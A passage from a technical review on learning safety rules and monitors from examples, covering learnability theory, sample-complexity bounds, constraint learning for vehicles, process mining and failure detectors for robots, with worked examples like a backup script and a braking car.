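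That last condition is hard to meet, because updates and new tasks change how often each run occurs. Horning noted that the examples need not be fully independent if their relative frequencies stabilize. Vitányi and Chater allow much more general dependence between examples, but then several distributions may fit the same sequence, and their learner finds only one.

### Useful rules without identification

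A monitor can be useful even if its rule never stops changing. In the retry family, one learner always sets the limit at the longest run seen so far. It fails by Gold's standard because it never settles under L∞, but it never permits a violation, whether the true rule is L₅ or L∞. It raises a false alarm only when an acceptable run is longer than every earlier one. If the runs are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the chance that the next run is longer than all N earlier ones is at most 1/(N + 1), so after 999 runs it is at most one in a thousand.

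It works so well because one of any two retry rules is tighter than the other. Automata lack this property, which is why one of the tightest rules for the backup script permitted a violation. Lange and colleagues describe a learner that outputs the intersection of the candidates consistent with the log. When the number of states is limited, this is the same as enforcing all the tightest rules together, which was safe for the backup script but raised many false alarms.

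An agent that chooses its own actions has an easier task than a monitor, because it only has to find some acceptable runs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) builds on Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result that, for any countable family of infinite languages, an algorithm that sees only positive examples can eventually produce only valid new strings. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed that their algorithm's outputs are varied but sometimes invalid at first, and become less varied as the algorithm becomes reliable.

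Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable for most families and a large class of generators, including those that predict one token at a time. For these families, no such generator can learn from positive examples alone to produce every valid string and no invalid ones. With negative examples as well, it can do so for every countable family. For runs, this suggests that safe examples can be enough for an agent to act safely within a narrow range, but that it usually needs failures or some other outside information to use the full range of behavior the rule allows.

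Gold's theorem therefore shows that safe runs are not enough without further assumptions, but failures aren't the only remedy. A limit on the number of states or a known minimum probability can also exclude rules that are too loose. These assumptions help only if the engineer has good reason to believe them, which an experiment can check for a particular rule. The engineer could run a disposable copy of the script 1,000 times with no limit on retries, under the same conditions as the real one. If about 60 runs had more than three retries, the absence of such runs from a long real log would be strong evidence of a limit. If none did, their absence would be very weak evidence, and the engineer would need a labelled failure or someone who knows the rule. The experiment works only for hazards that someone has already thought of and can reproduce harmlessly.

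## How many examples each approach needs

Engineers have limited runs and limited time to review them, so it matters how many runs each approach needs to reach a usable rule. Learning theorists measure this with the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which assumes that runs are drawn independently from one fixed source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a rule that misjudges at most a share ε of future runs from that source. A PAC learner must do this with a number of runs that is set in advance and works for every source, whereas identification in the limit only requires the learner to succeed eventually.

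### Labelled runs drawn at random

Suppose the true rule belongs to a finite set H of candidates and the learner returns any candidate that is consistent with n labelled runs. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give the standard result, which is that the learner succeeds if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Notes from the University of Wisconsin derive this bound and credit it to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. A rule that misjudges more than a fraction ε of runs fits all n labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the bound.

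For a million formulas with ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is (13.82 + 3.00)/0.05, or 337 runs. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of formulas, so a billion formulas would need only 138 more runs.

Notes from the University of Washington give a version of the bound for rules of different lengths. If a consistent rule takes fewer than b bits to write down, its error is at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. At the same settings, a 20-bit rule needs about 340 runs and a 60-bit rule about 890. Needing fewer runs is a better argument for small formulas than readability is, though it doesn't imply that the true rule is short.

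### When failures are rare

Suppose one run in 1,000 is a failure. The rule "allow everything" misclassifies only 0.1% of runs, so it meets the 5% target without any learning. It will probably fit the data too, since there is a 71% chance that 337 random runs contain no failures.

A learner that must miss no more than a tenth of the failures needs ε = 0.0001, which raises the bound to about 168,000 labelled runs. Labelling them would take 2,800 hours at a minute per run, and only about 168 would be failures. Because random labelling wastes almost all of this time on successful runs, engineers usually select the failures.

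The same argument works if the engineer draws successful and failed runs separately, each at random from all runs of its kind. The table again uses a million formulas and an overall δ of 0.05, split equally between the two kinds of error.

| Goal | Labelled runs needed |
|---|---|
| Miss at most 10% of failures | 176 failures |
| Raise false alarms on at most 5% of acceptable runs | 351 acceptable runs |
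| Raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of acceptable runs | 17,505 acceptable runs |

The first two goals together require 527 labels, but the resulting monitor could raise too many false alarms to be practical. Among 100,000 runs with 100 failures, it might raise 5,000. Meeting the third goal reduces that to about 100. Selection therefore solves the shortage of failures, but a low false-alarm rate still requires many acceptable runs, though these are easy to collect.

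Selection also changes what the guarantee covers. According to the University of Washington notes, the PAC model assumes that training runs and later test runs come from the same source. If the failures come from an incident log, the 10% limit applies only to the kinds of failure that people notice and report. If a reviewer picks the most instructive cases, it applies only to failures like those. The monitor could then miss a common but hard-to-notice failure every time.

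### Safe runs and the tightest rule

A learner trained only on safe runs can sometimes avoid the problem of rare failures. Suppose a machine must keep its speed within an unknown range, and the learner records one speed per run. The tightest range that fits the data extends from the lowest recorded speed to the highest. This range lies inside the true one, so it never permits a violation, however rare violations are.

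The learner's only errors are false alarms near the two ends of the true range. If a strip at each end contains 2.5% of the safe runs, a learner that has seen a speed in each strip raises false alarms on at most 5% of safe runs. The chance that n runs miss at least one strip is at most 2e^(−0.025n), which falls below 0.05 once n reaches 148. Mohri's *Foundations of Machine Learning* uses the same argument for a rectangle, with four strips.

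The method works because the overlap of two ranges is also a range. In general, the learner can output the intersection of all candidates consistent with the examples, known as the closure of the sample. If the true rule is a candidate, this intersection permits no violations. The number of examples needed then depends on how fast the false alarms decrease.

For some families of rules, errors may not decrease at all when the learner sees only safe runs. Suppose a robot's permitted combinations of speed and load form a half-plane, bounded by an unknown straight line, and many possible readings lie on a circle. A straight line can cut off any one of them and leave the rest on the permitted side. If the learner has seen only a few of the safe readings, it can't distinguish the forbidden one from the safe ones it hasn't seen. Accepting unseen readings lets the violation through, and rejecting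 them raises false alarms on most safe runs. More data doesn't help, because the circle can hold as many readings as needed to outnumber the sample.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that a learner can succeed from safe runs alone exactly when its family of rules has a finite VC dimension after adding all finite intersections of those rules. The VC dimension is the largest number of runs that the rules in a family can label in every possible combination. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, but their intersections include polygons with any number of corners, which can pick out any selection of points on a circle. Adding the intersections therefore makes the VC dimension infinite, so half-planes can't be learned from safe runs alone.

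Any finite family meets this condition, but learning may still take too many runs to be practical. Suppose every run consists of 20 yes/no choices, which gives 1,048,576 complete runs, and the rule forbids at most one of them. At the usual settings, the standard bound is 338 labelled runs. From safe runs alone, the closure rejects every run not yet seen. If safe runs occur equally often, the learner needs about 3.1 million of them before the false-alarm rate falls to 5%. This number grows with the size of the family, while the bound for labelled runs grows with its logarithm.

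### Adding unlabelled runs

In Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, the learner also receives runs from a reference source, and nobody has to label them. The source must cover whatever the real system does. Formally, for some known σ between 0 and 1 and some known q ≥ 1, every set S of runs must satisfy

real frequency of S ≤ (1/σ) · (reference frequency of S)^(1/q).

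For example, a reference log that takes half its runs from the real system and half from anywhere else satisfies this with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. Lee and colleagues prove that every family with a finite VC dimension then becomes learnable. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of safe runs and reference runs needed is

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q).

The unlabelled reference runs help the learner distinguish a forbidden region from one the system never visits. If a machine's safe runs skip the speeds between 40 and 50 but its unlabelled runs often include them, those speeds are probably forbidden. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for rules like this, where the permitted values form several separate ranges.

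Picking an arbitrary rule that fits the examples still fails, because "allow everything" also fits them. Lee and colleagues instead solve a series of constrained optimisation problems, and the rule they find may lie outside the original family of rules.

An engineer with some confirmed safe runs and a large unreviewed log could use this result, but it suits common failures better than rare ones. With σ = 1/2 and q = 1, the factor 1/(εσ)² grows from 1,600 at ε = 0.05 to 400 million at ε = 0.0001. A further assumption about the reference source reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

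### Adding questions

Valiant's 1984 paper is usually cited for the PAC model, but it defined a different one, as Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* In Valiant's model, the learner receives only acceptable examples but may ask whether any other example is acceptable. The rule it learns may raise false alarms on up to a share ε of acceptable runs but must not permit any violation.

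Questions make half-planes learnable. For the robot, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the smallest convex polygon that contains all the safe readings.
2. At one corner, extend the two sides that meet there, and add a third line to form a triangle around the whole polygon.
3. Ask whether the three corners of the triangle are acceptable. If they are, accept everything inside the triangle and stop.
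4. Otherwise, try the next corner of the polygon.

Three acceptable answers are enough because a half-plane that contains a triangle's corners contains the whole triangle. Hanneke and colleagues prove that at least one corner of the polygon always works. The number of safe readings needed grows only as log(1/δ)/ε, because triangles are simple shapes. Hanneke and colleagues also extend the method to d measurements, where the number of questions grows roughly as d³.

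The main theorem covers examples described by d yes/no features. A family of rules is learnable in Valiant's model exactly when, for any set of acceptable examples, the learner can ask a series of questions whose answers leave only rules that accept the whole set. The number of questions must be at most polynomial in d, and the learner may choose each question based on earlier answers.

Rules that forbid at most one combination of 20 choices fail this test, because an answer about one combination reveals almost nothing about the others. Rules that give each choice a weight and limit the total also fail, since they too can single out any one combination. Questions are therefore most useful to an engineer when one answer shows whether many runs are safe. This is often possible when the rule is a limit on a continuous measurement, but not when it forbids arbitrary combinations of switches.

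### Requiring a rule in a fixed format

The closure may not have the form the engineer wants. For the maintenance script, enforcing all three of the tightest three-state rules together takes a four-state automaton. A learner that must return a member of the original family is called a proper learner.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that a proper learner can succeed from safe runs alone exactly when the family of rules has finite VC dimension and satisfies "uniform exterior separability". The second condition means that for every η > 0 there is a number M such that, for every finite set of safe runs that some rule fits, one can list M consistent rules of which at most a share η accept any given run outside the closure. The learner then picks a rule from the list at random, so it is unlikely to permit any particular violation.

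Natarajan conjectured in 1987 that a proper learner needs a family closed under intersection. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this with a family in which each rule allows only run 1, only run 2, or both plus one other run from an infinite list. If a learner has seen runs 1 and 2, the rule must allow a third run, but the examples don't reveal which one. A learner that picks the third run at random from N possibilities has at most a 1/N chance of permitting any particular forbidden run.

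This trick doesn't help with automata or formulas of limited size, because those families are finite. In any list drawn from a finite family H, some rule makes up at least 1/|H| of the entries. If the closure isn't in H, that rule accepts a run outside the closure, so the condition fails for any η below 1/|H|.

The script shows that every three-state safety rule that fits "b d", "r b d" and "r r" permits at least one of the runs "r d", "b d d" and "b d b d". So however the learner chooses among these rules, even at random, it permits a particular one of the three runs with probability at least one third. But for each of the three, some three-state rule that fits the log forbids it. So no number of safe runs fixed in advance can guarantee a good three-state rule for every source. The search for the tightest automaton still settles on the right rule eventually, but the safe runs it needs may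 be extremely rare.

A monitor that can enforce the closure directly avoids this difficulty.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a family with a VC dimension of 2 that a randomised proper learner can learn from positive examples alone. The usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, can neither prove nor disprove that a proper learner without randomness exists for it.

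This doesn't affect learning rules from recorded events, because the family in question needs an infinite set of possible examples too large to put in a numbered list, whereas the finite runs over a finite alphabet can be listed. For sets that can be listed, Ben-David and colleagues prove that a deterministic proper learner exists exactly when the family meets the two conditions above and contains the closure of every single run it can accept.

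### Why some examples are worth more than others

All these bounds count examples, but some examples teach much more than others. Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, shows this with a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes built of blocks. The program learned most from near misses, which are scenes that fall just short of the concept. If a scene differed from an arch only because its two uprights touched, the program could conclude that the uprights of an arch must not touch. If the top block had also been missing, the program could not have determined which difference mattered.

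The effect is easy to calculate for a simple kind of safety rule. Suppose a script can perform 20 different checks before deleting data, and the rule requires an unknown subset of them. There are 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million. The table shows how many of them a single run eliminates if the script deletes data after skipping some of the checks.

| Checks skipped | Ruled out if the run is a failure | Ruled out if the run is acceptable |
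|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20 | one rule | all but one rule |

A failed run that skipped only one check shows that the check was necessary, but a failed run that skipped 10 shows only that at least one of them was. Acceptable runs are most informative when they skipped many checks, because none of those checks was necessary in that run. Even a long log is therefore a poor source for this rule if its acceptable runs skipped few checks and its failures skipped many.

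A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for near misses. It can ask about 20 runs, each skipping a different check, and the answers determine the rule exactly. No method can guarantee fewer questions, because each yes/no answer can at best halve the candidates, and a million candidates take 20 halvings. Roy and Huang report a similar number, an average of 16.2 labels in searches over as many as 5.1 million candidate formulas. This is below the 23 halvings that 5.1 million different rules would need, partly because many formulas mean the same thing and partly because most searches involved fewer candidates.

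A learner can't always find a question that halves the set of candidate rules. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) measures this with the star number, which is the size of the largest set of examples where some rule in the family has, for each example, a rival that disagrees with it on that example and no other in the set. A single threshold, such as a maximum number of retries, has a star number of 2, and the learner can find the threshold by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. The star number is infinite for ranges and half-planes.

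In the example with 20 yes/no choices and at most one forbidden run, the star number is 1,048,576. A learner that asks about one run at a time may have to ask about every possible run, but a single recorded failure identifies the rule immediately. The case for keeping failure records is strongest here, where nobody would have known which run to ask about.

### The best possible set of examples

Theorists also study a teacher who knows the rule and chooses the examples, which gives a lower limit on how many examples any learner could need. *Adaptive Teaching of Temporal Logic Formulas to Learners with Preferences* (Xu, Chen and Topcu, 2020) describes 15 candidate formulas, each requiring one of three signals to appear within a deadline of zero to four steps. If the rule is "A within two steps" and the learner has no preference among the formulas, one failure and one success are enough. For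 example, the failure "B C C A" and the success "B B A" rule out the other 14 formulas because A arrives one step too late in the first and on the last allowed step in the second.

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on teaching with acceptable runs alone. If the learner ranks its candidate rules in a fixed order, the teacher can succeed only if the learner prefers the correct rule to every looser one. When the candidates include "true", the formula that every run satisfies, a learner that prefers the smallest formula does not meet this condition, and neither does a learner with no preference.

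If the learner has a suitable preference among formulas, leaving out failures can add few extra examples. In one test, the learner preferred stricter formulas and chose from sets of 90, 180 or 270 candidates. Teaching it with only acceptable runs took at most 20% more examples. That result depends on a teacher who knows which acceptable runs lie closest to the boundary, and an ordinary log of safe runs may not contain those runs.

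Even a perfect teacher can't always make a formula identifiable from finitely many runs. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) work out which sets of LTL operators guarantee that this is possible when each run is finite. No set that includes "until" does, nor does any set that combines a temporal operator with both "and" and "or", because two formulas may disagree only on runs longer than any the teacher has shown. Limiting the size of the formulas solves this problem, because the teacher then needs at most one run to rule out each rival formula.

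Another solution is to label patterns instead of single runs. ten Cate and colleagues use patterns in which a step or a short sequence may repeat any number of times. For the maintenance script, three patterns are enough to determine the backup rule among all possible rules:

- any number of reads: acceptable
- any number of reads, then a backup, then anything: acceptable
- any number of reads, then a delete, then anything: unacceptable

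Every run fits exactly one pattern. A person who can confirm these patterns provides far more information than one who labels individual runs, but patterns are harder to judge correctly.

Teaching a safety rule can take many more failed runs than successful ones. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2022) studies formulas that require several sequences of events all to occur, in any interleaving. A polynomial number of negative examples is always enough for these formulas, but some need more than polynomially many positive ones. Negating such a formula gives a safety rule that forbids a run from completing all the sequences. Negation also swaps the positive and negative labels, so a teacher may need a huge number of failures to show that every interleaving is forbidden.

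### Measurements still missing

The bounds describe the worst case, and real rules may need far fewer examples. Existing experiments don't show how many fewer. The label counts for TraCeS, for example, come from comparisons between methods that also differ in other ways. The teaching experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison because it teaches the same kind of learner using lessons with and without failures, but its teacher already knows the rule.

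A more useful experiment would plot learning curves for safe runs, random labelled runs, selected failures and questions. All four would use the same candidate rules and the same amount of reviewer time (enough for 20, 100 or 500 labels, for example), including time spent checking safe runs. The researchers would vary the failure rate from one in 10 to one in 10,000, and plot missed violations and false alarms separately.

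If real safety rules behave like speed ranges, a learner trained only on safe runs should miss no violations, and its false alarms should fall rapidly as it sees more runs. If they behave like forbidden combinations of switches, its false alarms should stay high even after many safe runs, although one recorded failure would be enough to identify the forbidden combination.

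## How the choice of examples changes the rule that is learned

Two learned rules can agree on almost every recorded run even if one has hundreds of conditions and the other only four, or if one refers to the dangerous event and the other to something that merely happened alongside it. These differences matter most when the system changes, because the rule is then applied to runs unlike those it was learned from.

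### What safe demonstrations show about a braking car

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and the only rule is that it must not hit the wall. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit the wall. The brakes reduce the car's speed by 8 metres per second every second, so from 20 metres per second it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is still moving that fast 10 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is certain. Control engineers call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable the backward reachable tube. For this car, the tube contains the failure set and every state in which the distance to the wall is less than v²/16, where v is the speed.

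Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under idealised conditions inverse constraint learning recovers the tube, not the failure set. The first step of their proof applies to any method that learns from safe demonstrations. Suppose we add a second rule, that the driver must never be 10 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. The best driving stays the same, because any driver in that state will hit the wall, which the first rule already forbids. Safe runs therefore can't show whether the driver was following one rule or both.

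The second step explains why the learner returns the larger set. In the first round of a training loop like that of Kim and colleagues, the policy has no constraint, and its built-in randomness takes it to every state. The best classifier for telling its states from the expert's then gives state s the score

ĉ(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert also behaves somewhat randomly and visits every state from which it can stay safe, the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

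Real experts rarely meet this last condition, so the learner also forbids safe states that the experts never visited. A learner that is penalized for each state it forbids may instead forbid only part of the tube, since that can be enough to keep the policy away from the wall.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a round obstacle while disturbances pushed it off course. One version of the vehicle could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. Expert policies that knew the obstacle's location supplied about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and a numerical solver computed the true tubes for comparison. The less agile vehicle had a larger tube, and its demonstrations produced a larger learned constraint. Both learned constraints resembled their tubes, with some errors where the demonstrations were sparse.

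For the agile vehicle, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the difference because they mostly used agile robots. This similarity may also explain why Anwar and colleagues could move a learned constraint from one simulated robot to two others without trouble.

For a monitor on the same car, the tube is more useful than the failure set, because a run has no bad prefix in the formal sense until the collision, and an alarm at that moment is too late.

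### Moving the constraint to a vehicle with other brakes

The failure set depends only on the wall, but the tube also depends on the brakes. A truck with brakes half as strong as the car's needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

| Constraint learned from | Used on | Distance it requires at 20 m/s | Distance the vehicle needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Car | 50 m | 25 m |
| Car | Truck | 25 m | 50 m |

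Qadri and colleagues point out that in the first case the car has to keep twice the distance it needs, and that the rule may be impossible to follow in some settings. They conclude that the second case also leads to excessive caution, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. The truck's tube contains all of the car's tube, so a truck that can still stop in time can brake without breaking the car's constraint. A planner that looks far enough ahead would make the truck start braking at 50 metres, which is the correct distance for it.

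The danger in the second case is a missed violation. A monitor that checks only the current state would allow the truck to be 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second because the car could stop from there, even though the truck could not. An engineer who moves a learned constraint to a vehicle with weaker brakes therefore has to recalculate which states are recoverable.

Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the car and the truck, the combined rule would require the car's 25 metres. Adding vehicles with better brakes would bring the rule closer to the failure set, but it could never require less than the shortest stopping distance among them.

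Another way to recover the constraint itself is to use knowledge of how the demonstrator avoids danger. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers robots whose safety filters adjust their planned actions. An observer that knows the filter's structure can infer the constraint from another robot's filtered actions. The paper gives conditions under which this is possible, proves that the method converges, and tests it in simulations and on four-legged robots.

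### Whether labelled failures would recover the failure set

The answer depends on what the labels describe. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, label individual observations, for example according to whether sweets have already spilled from a bag. A classifier trained on these labels learns the failure set. The dynamics come from a separate world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The method then finds the unavoidable failures by solving

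V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }.

Here z is the current state and z′ is the predicted state after action a. The classifier's output ℓ(z) is negative if the failure has already happened, and V(z) is negative if no sequence of actions can prevent it. For the car 10 metres from the wall, ℓ is positive and V is negative. In tests, the resulting filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

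The classifier represents the failure set and the world model represents the dynamics, so an engineer could in principle keep the classifier and retrain only the world model for a truck. This is an inference from the design, and Nakamura and colleagues did not demonstrate it. The classifier would also have to recognise the same failures in the truck's camera images.

A learner given only one label per run would probably not recover the failure set. Every run in which the car is 10 metres from the wall at full speed ends in a crash, so that state is as reliable a sign of a failed run as the collision itself. A learner given the repeated labels used in the TraCeS experiments, which recorded whether a violation had happened so far, would come closer to recovering the set. This too is an inference, and testing it would require training the same learner on the same vehicle with both kinds of label.

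### Rules mined from business records

Process mining offers a more direct comparison between rules learned from acceptable runs and rules learned from both kinds. Researchers in this field infer a model of a business process from records of how staff handled each case. Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021), in *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things*, present NegDis, which builds its rules from fixed templates such as "X must occur" or "Y needs an earlier X":

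1. List every rule that the templates can form from the recorded events.
2. Keep the rules that all the acceptable runs satisfy.
3. For each failed run, list the remaining rules that it breaks.
4. Choose a set of rules that includes at least one from each of these lists. The user can ask for the most general set, the most specific or the simplest, which is the one with the fewest logical consequences.

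The maintenance script shows how failed runs affect which rules are learned. Suppose the templates are "X must occur", "the run starts with X", "X is followed by Y at some point" and "Y needs an earlier X". Given the acceptable runs "b d", "r b d" and "r r", step 2 keeps two rules between different events: every backup is followed by a delete, and every delete needs an earlier backup. The failed run "r d" breaks only the second rule, so NegDis returns that one. A miner that keeps every rule that holds in the acceptable runs would return both, and the first rule would cause a false alarm whenever the script made a backup and deleted nothing.

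Chesani and colleagues compared NegDis with Declare Miner, a tool that learns only from acceptable runs. They used records from a cervical cancer screening programme, a hospital's sepsis patients and a bank's loan applications. An expert had labelled the screening records by whether they followed the protocol. In the other records, "failed" meant only that the case took longer than the mean or median time.

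| Records | Rules, NegDis | Rules, Declare Miner | Failed runs rejected by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 4 | 323 | 100% |
| Sepsis, slower than the mean | 8 | 210 | 4.25% |
| Sepsis, slower than the median | 14 | 202 | 26.86% |
| Loans, slower than the mean | 12 | 514 | 1.42% |
| Loans, slower than the median | 22 | 532 | 36.59% |

The two tools reject the same share of failed runs because both can reject a run only if it breaks a rule that all the acceptable runs satisfy. NegDis uses the failures only to identify which of those rules matter. The percentages for sepsis and loans are low because the order of events explains little about why a case was slow.

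The tools can still differ on new runs. When Chesani and colleagues tested them on 157 screening records held back from training, NegDis judged 97.57% correctly and Declare Miner 96.79%, a difference of about one record. Declare Miner caught every violation, so its roughly five mistakes were all false alarms. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell how many of NegDis's mistakes were missed violations, or which tool's rules were safer. NegDis has a clearer advantage in that a doctor can check its four rules but would struggle to check Declare Miner's 323.

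Learning from acceptable runs alone can also produce a rule that is too loose. Norouzifar and van der Aalst (2023), in *Discovering Process Models that Support Desired Behavior and Avoid Undesired Behavior*, give an example in which a standard miner learns a flowchart from the desired runs and the flowchart also accepts all the undesired ones. The miner repeatedly splits the events into groups that occur in sequence, as alternatives, in parallel or in a loop. The paper's own method, IMbi, chooses each split by minimising

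cost on the desired runs − ratio × cost on the undesired runs,

where the cost counts the ways in which the runs depart from the split, and the user sets the ratio between 0 and 1.

The test of IMbi used 31,509 loan applications, divided by whether staff had called the customer about incomplete files. The standard miner's flowchart accepted undesired runs at a rate 7 percentage points higher than desired ones. IMbi improved most when the ratio reached 0.6 and got worse above 0.8, where the undesired runs had too much influence on the splits.

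Declare Miner and the flowchart miner both learned from acceptable runs alone, but they generalise differently. Declare Miner keeps every condition that the data allows, so its rules were too strict. The flowchart miner also allows orders of steps that do not appear in the recorded runs, so the standard flowchart was too loose.

*Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (Norouzifar and van der Aalst, 2025) gives a small example of the second problem, in which warehouse staff pick items, assemble a package and print a label. All six possible orders of these steps appear in the records.

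| First step | On-time deliveries | Problem deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 200 | 0 |
| Assemble | 100 | 100 |
| Label | 0 | 200 |

A standard model allows all six orders of the steps, so it accepts both on-time and problem deliveries. The paper's method learns the rule that picking must come first, which rejects every problem delivery but also a third of the on-time ones. The rule "never print the label first" would accept all the on-time deliveries and miss a third of the problem ones. No rule about the order of steps can avoid both errors, because the runs that start with assembly are identical in the two groups.

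### Separators that depend on an accident

A separating rule can use any difference between the recorded successes and failures, and the smallest difference may have nothing to do with the danger. Suppose the script's acceptable runs are "b d" and "b d b d", and its only failed run is "r d". The failed run contains a read (r) because someone had asked for one that day, and it also lacks the backup (b). The smallest safety automaton that separates these runs has two states and enforces the rule "never read". The backup rule needs three states, so a learner that selects smaller automata over larger ones will reject it.

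The learned rule forbids "r b d", which is harmless, and allows "d", the violation it was supposed to prevent. Either run, correctly labelled, would refute the rule. "r b d" is especially useful because it differs from the failure only in having the backup.

Learning a rule from a single failure is risky, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a log records 200 irrelevant events, each of which occurs independently in 2% of runs. With 50 acceptable runs and one failure, we should expect 200 × 0.98⁵⁰ × 0.02, or about 1.5, of these events to separate the runs perfectly by occurring in the failure and in no acceptable run. A second failure of the same kind reduces the expected number to about 0.03. But if both failures came from the same faulty version of the script, they would share many irrelevant details, and the second would help much less.

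Real data can be just as ambiguous about which rules to choose. On the cancer screening records, NegDis found more than 20 sets of rules that were equally good by its own criterion. In the 2025 study by Norouzifar and van der Aalst, two rules that covered almost the same loan applications received opposite weights, one as a sign of desirable runs and the other as a sign of undesirable ones. The researchers suspect that the overlap made the weights unstable, and advise against interpreting a single rule on its own.

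*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) shows the same problem in a neural network. The researchers trained an image classifier whose only examples of anomalies were blue digits. They then generated images to show what the classifier would consider normal, and these suggested it had learned that the colour blue was the anomaly. It didn't generalise to anomalies in other colours, such as a cyan five or a yellow eight.

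Robot failures that researchers stage for training may resemble one another. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models that judge from recordings whether a robot completed its task. The 2,197 recordings came from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. Five of the models had extra training on robot failures, and all five did worse than the models they were built from. A general-purpose model got the best score, 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

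Navasardyan and colleagues point out that staged failures can contain traces of how they were staged, and a detector can learn those traces instead of the failure. This is a plausible explanation for the poor results, but the benchmark doesn't separate it from other explanations, such as that the extra training may have damaged the models in other ways.

### Kinds of failure that the sample doesn't contain

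Even a correct separating rule covers only the hazards in the failure records it was learned from. Suppose the script must also never send customer files outside the company, but every recorded failure involves a missing backup. The smallest separating rule is the backup rule, which allows the script to send files anywhere. A tight rule would forbid sending customer files out, because no acceptable run includes that action.

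The tight rule has the opposite fault. If a programmer adds a harmless step that compresses old files, the tight rule forbids it along with sending, while the separating rule permits both. Neither rule can distinguish sending from compressing, because neither event appears in the data.

Tight rules suit settings where unfamiliar behaviour is usually dangerous. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found that a detector trained only on a robot's successful runs could catch kinds of failure it had never encountered. But unfamiliar behaviour can be harmless. In their review of such detectors, Navasardyan and colleagues report that some become less accurate when the lighting changes, new objects appear or someone rewords the robot's instructions.

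Adding labelled failures of one kind can make a detector worse at catching other kinds. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared detectors trained on normal data alone with versions that also learned from one kind of anomaly. They adjusted the alarm thresholds so that both versions had the same target false-alarm rate.

In one test, the detectors looked for misuse of the mobile phone spectrum. Training on one kind of misuse raised detection of that kind and a similar one from almost 0 to more than 93%, but detection of two other kinds fell by more than 50%. Detection of other kinds fell mainly when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data, and barely changed when they looked very different from it. Mixing two kinds of anomaly in training improved overall results, but detection of one unfamiliar kind still fell.

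This result complicates the advice to collect near misses, which by definition resemble acceptable runs. Near misses are the best evidence of where one boundary lies, but a detector trained on them may miss violations of other boundaries. The result applies to statistical detectors that must divide a fixed allowance of false alarms among all kinds of anomaly. The problem does not arise with logical rules if the learner adds each new prohibition to the existing ones instead of searching for a single new rule.

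### Using a tight limit and a separating rule together

The simplest way to combine the two rules is to allow a run only if both allow it. The combination misses a violation only if both rules miss it, but it raises a false alarm whenever either rule does. If one rule raises false alarms on 5% of acceptable runs and the other on 2%, the combination raises them on 5% to 7%.

For the maintenance script, one of the tightest three-state rules was "nothing may follow a delete", which permits the violation "r d". Among runs of up to four events, it allows 42 acceptable runs and four violations. Adding the backup rule removes all four violations, but the combination still forbids 21 of the 63 acceptable runs, while the backup rule alone forbids none. The tight rule is therefore worth keeping only if the script may have other hazards that are missing from the failure records.

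NegDis lets the user start from rules mined from acceptable runs, then adds rules only for the failures that the starting rules still allow.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, combine the two approaches for robots. They keep the failure classifier ℓ described earlier and train several networks to predict what happens after each action. Where the networks disagree strongly, the robot is probably in an unfamiliar situation. The combined safety score is

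min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where u is the disagreement, ε is the highest level allowed and κ is a scaling factor. The score is negative if the state is a known failure or if u exceeds ε. The filter then avoids every state from which a negative score is unavoidable.

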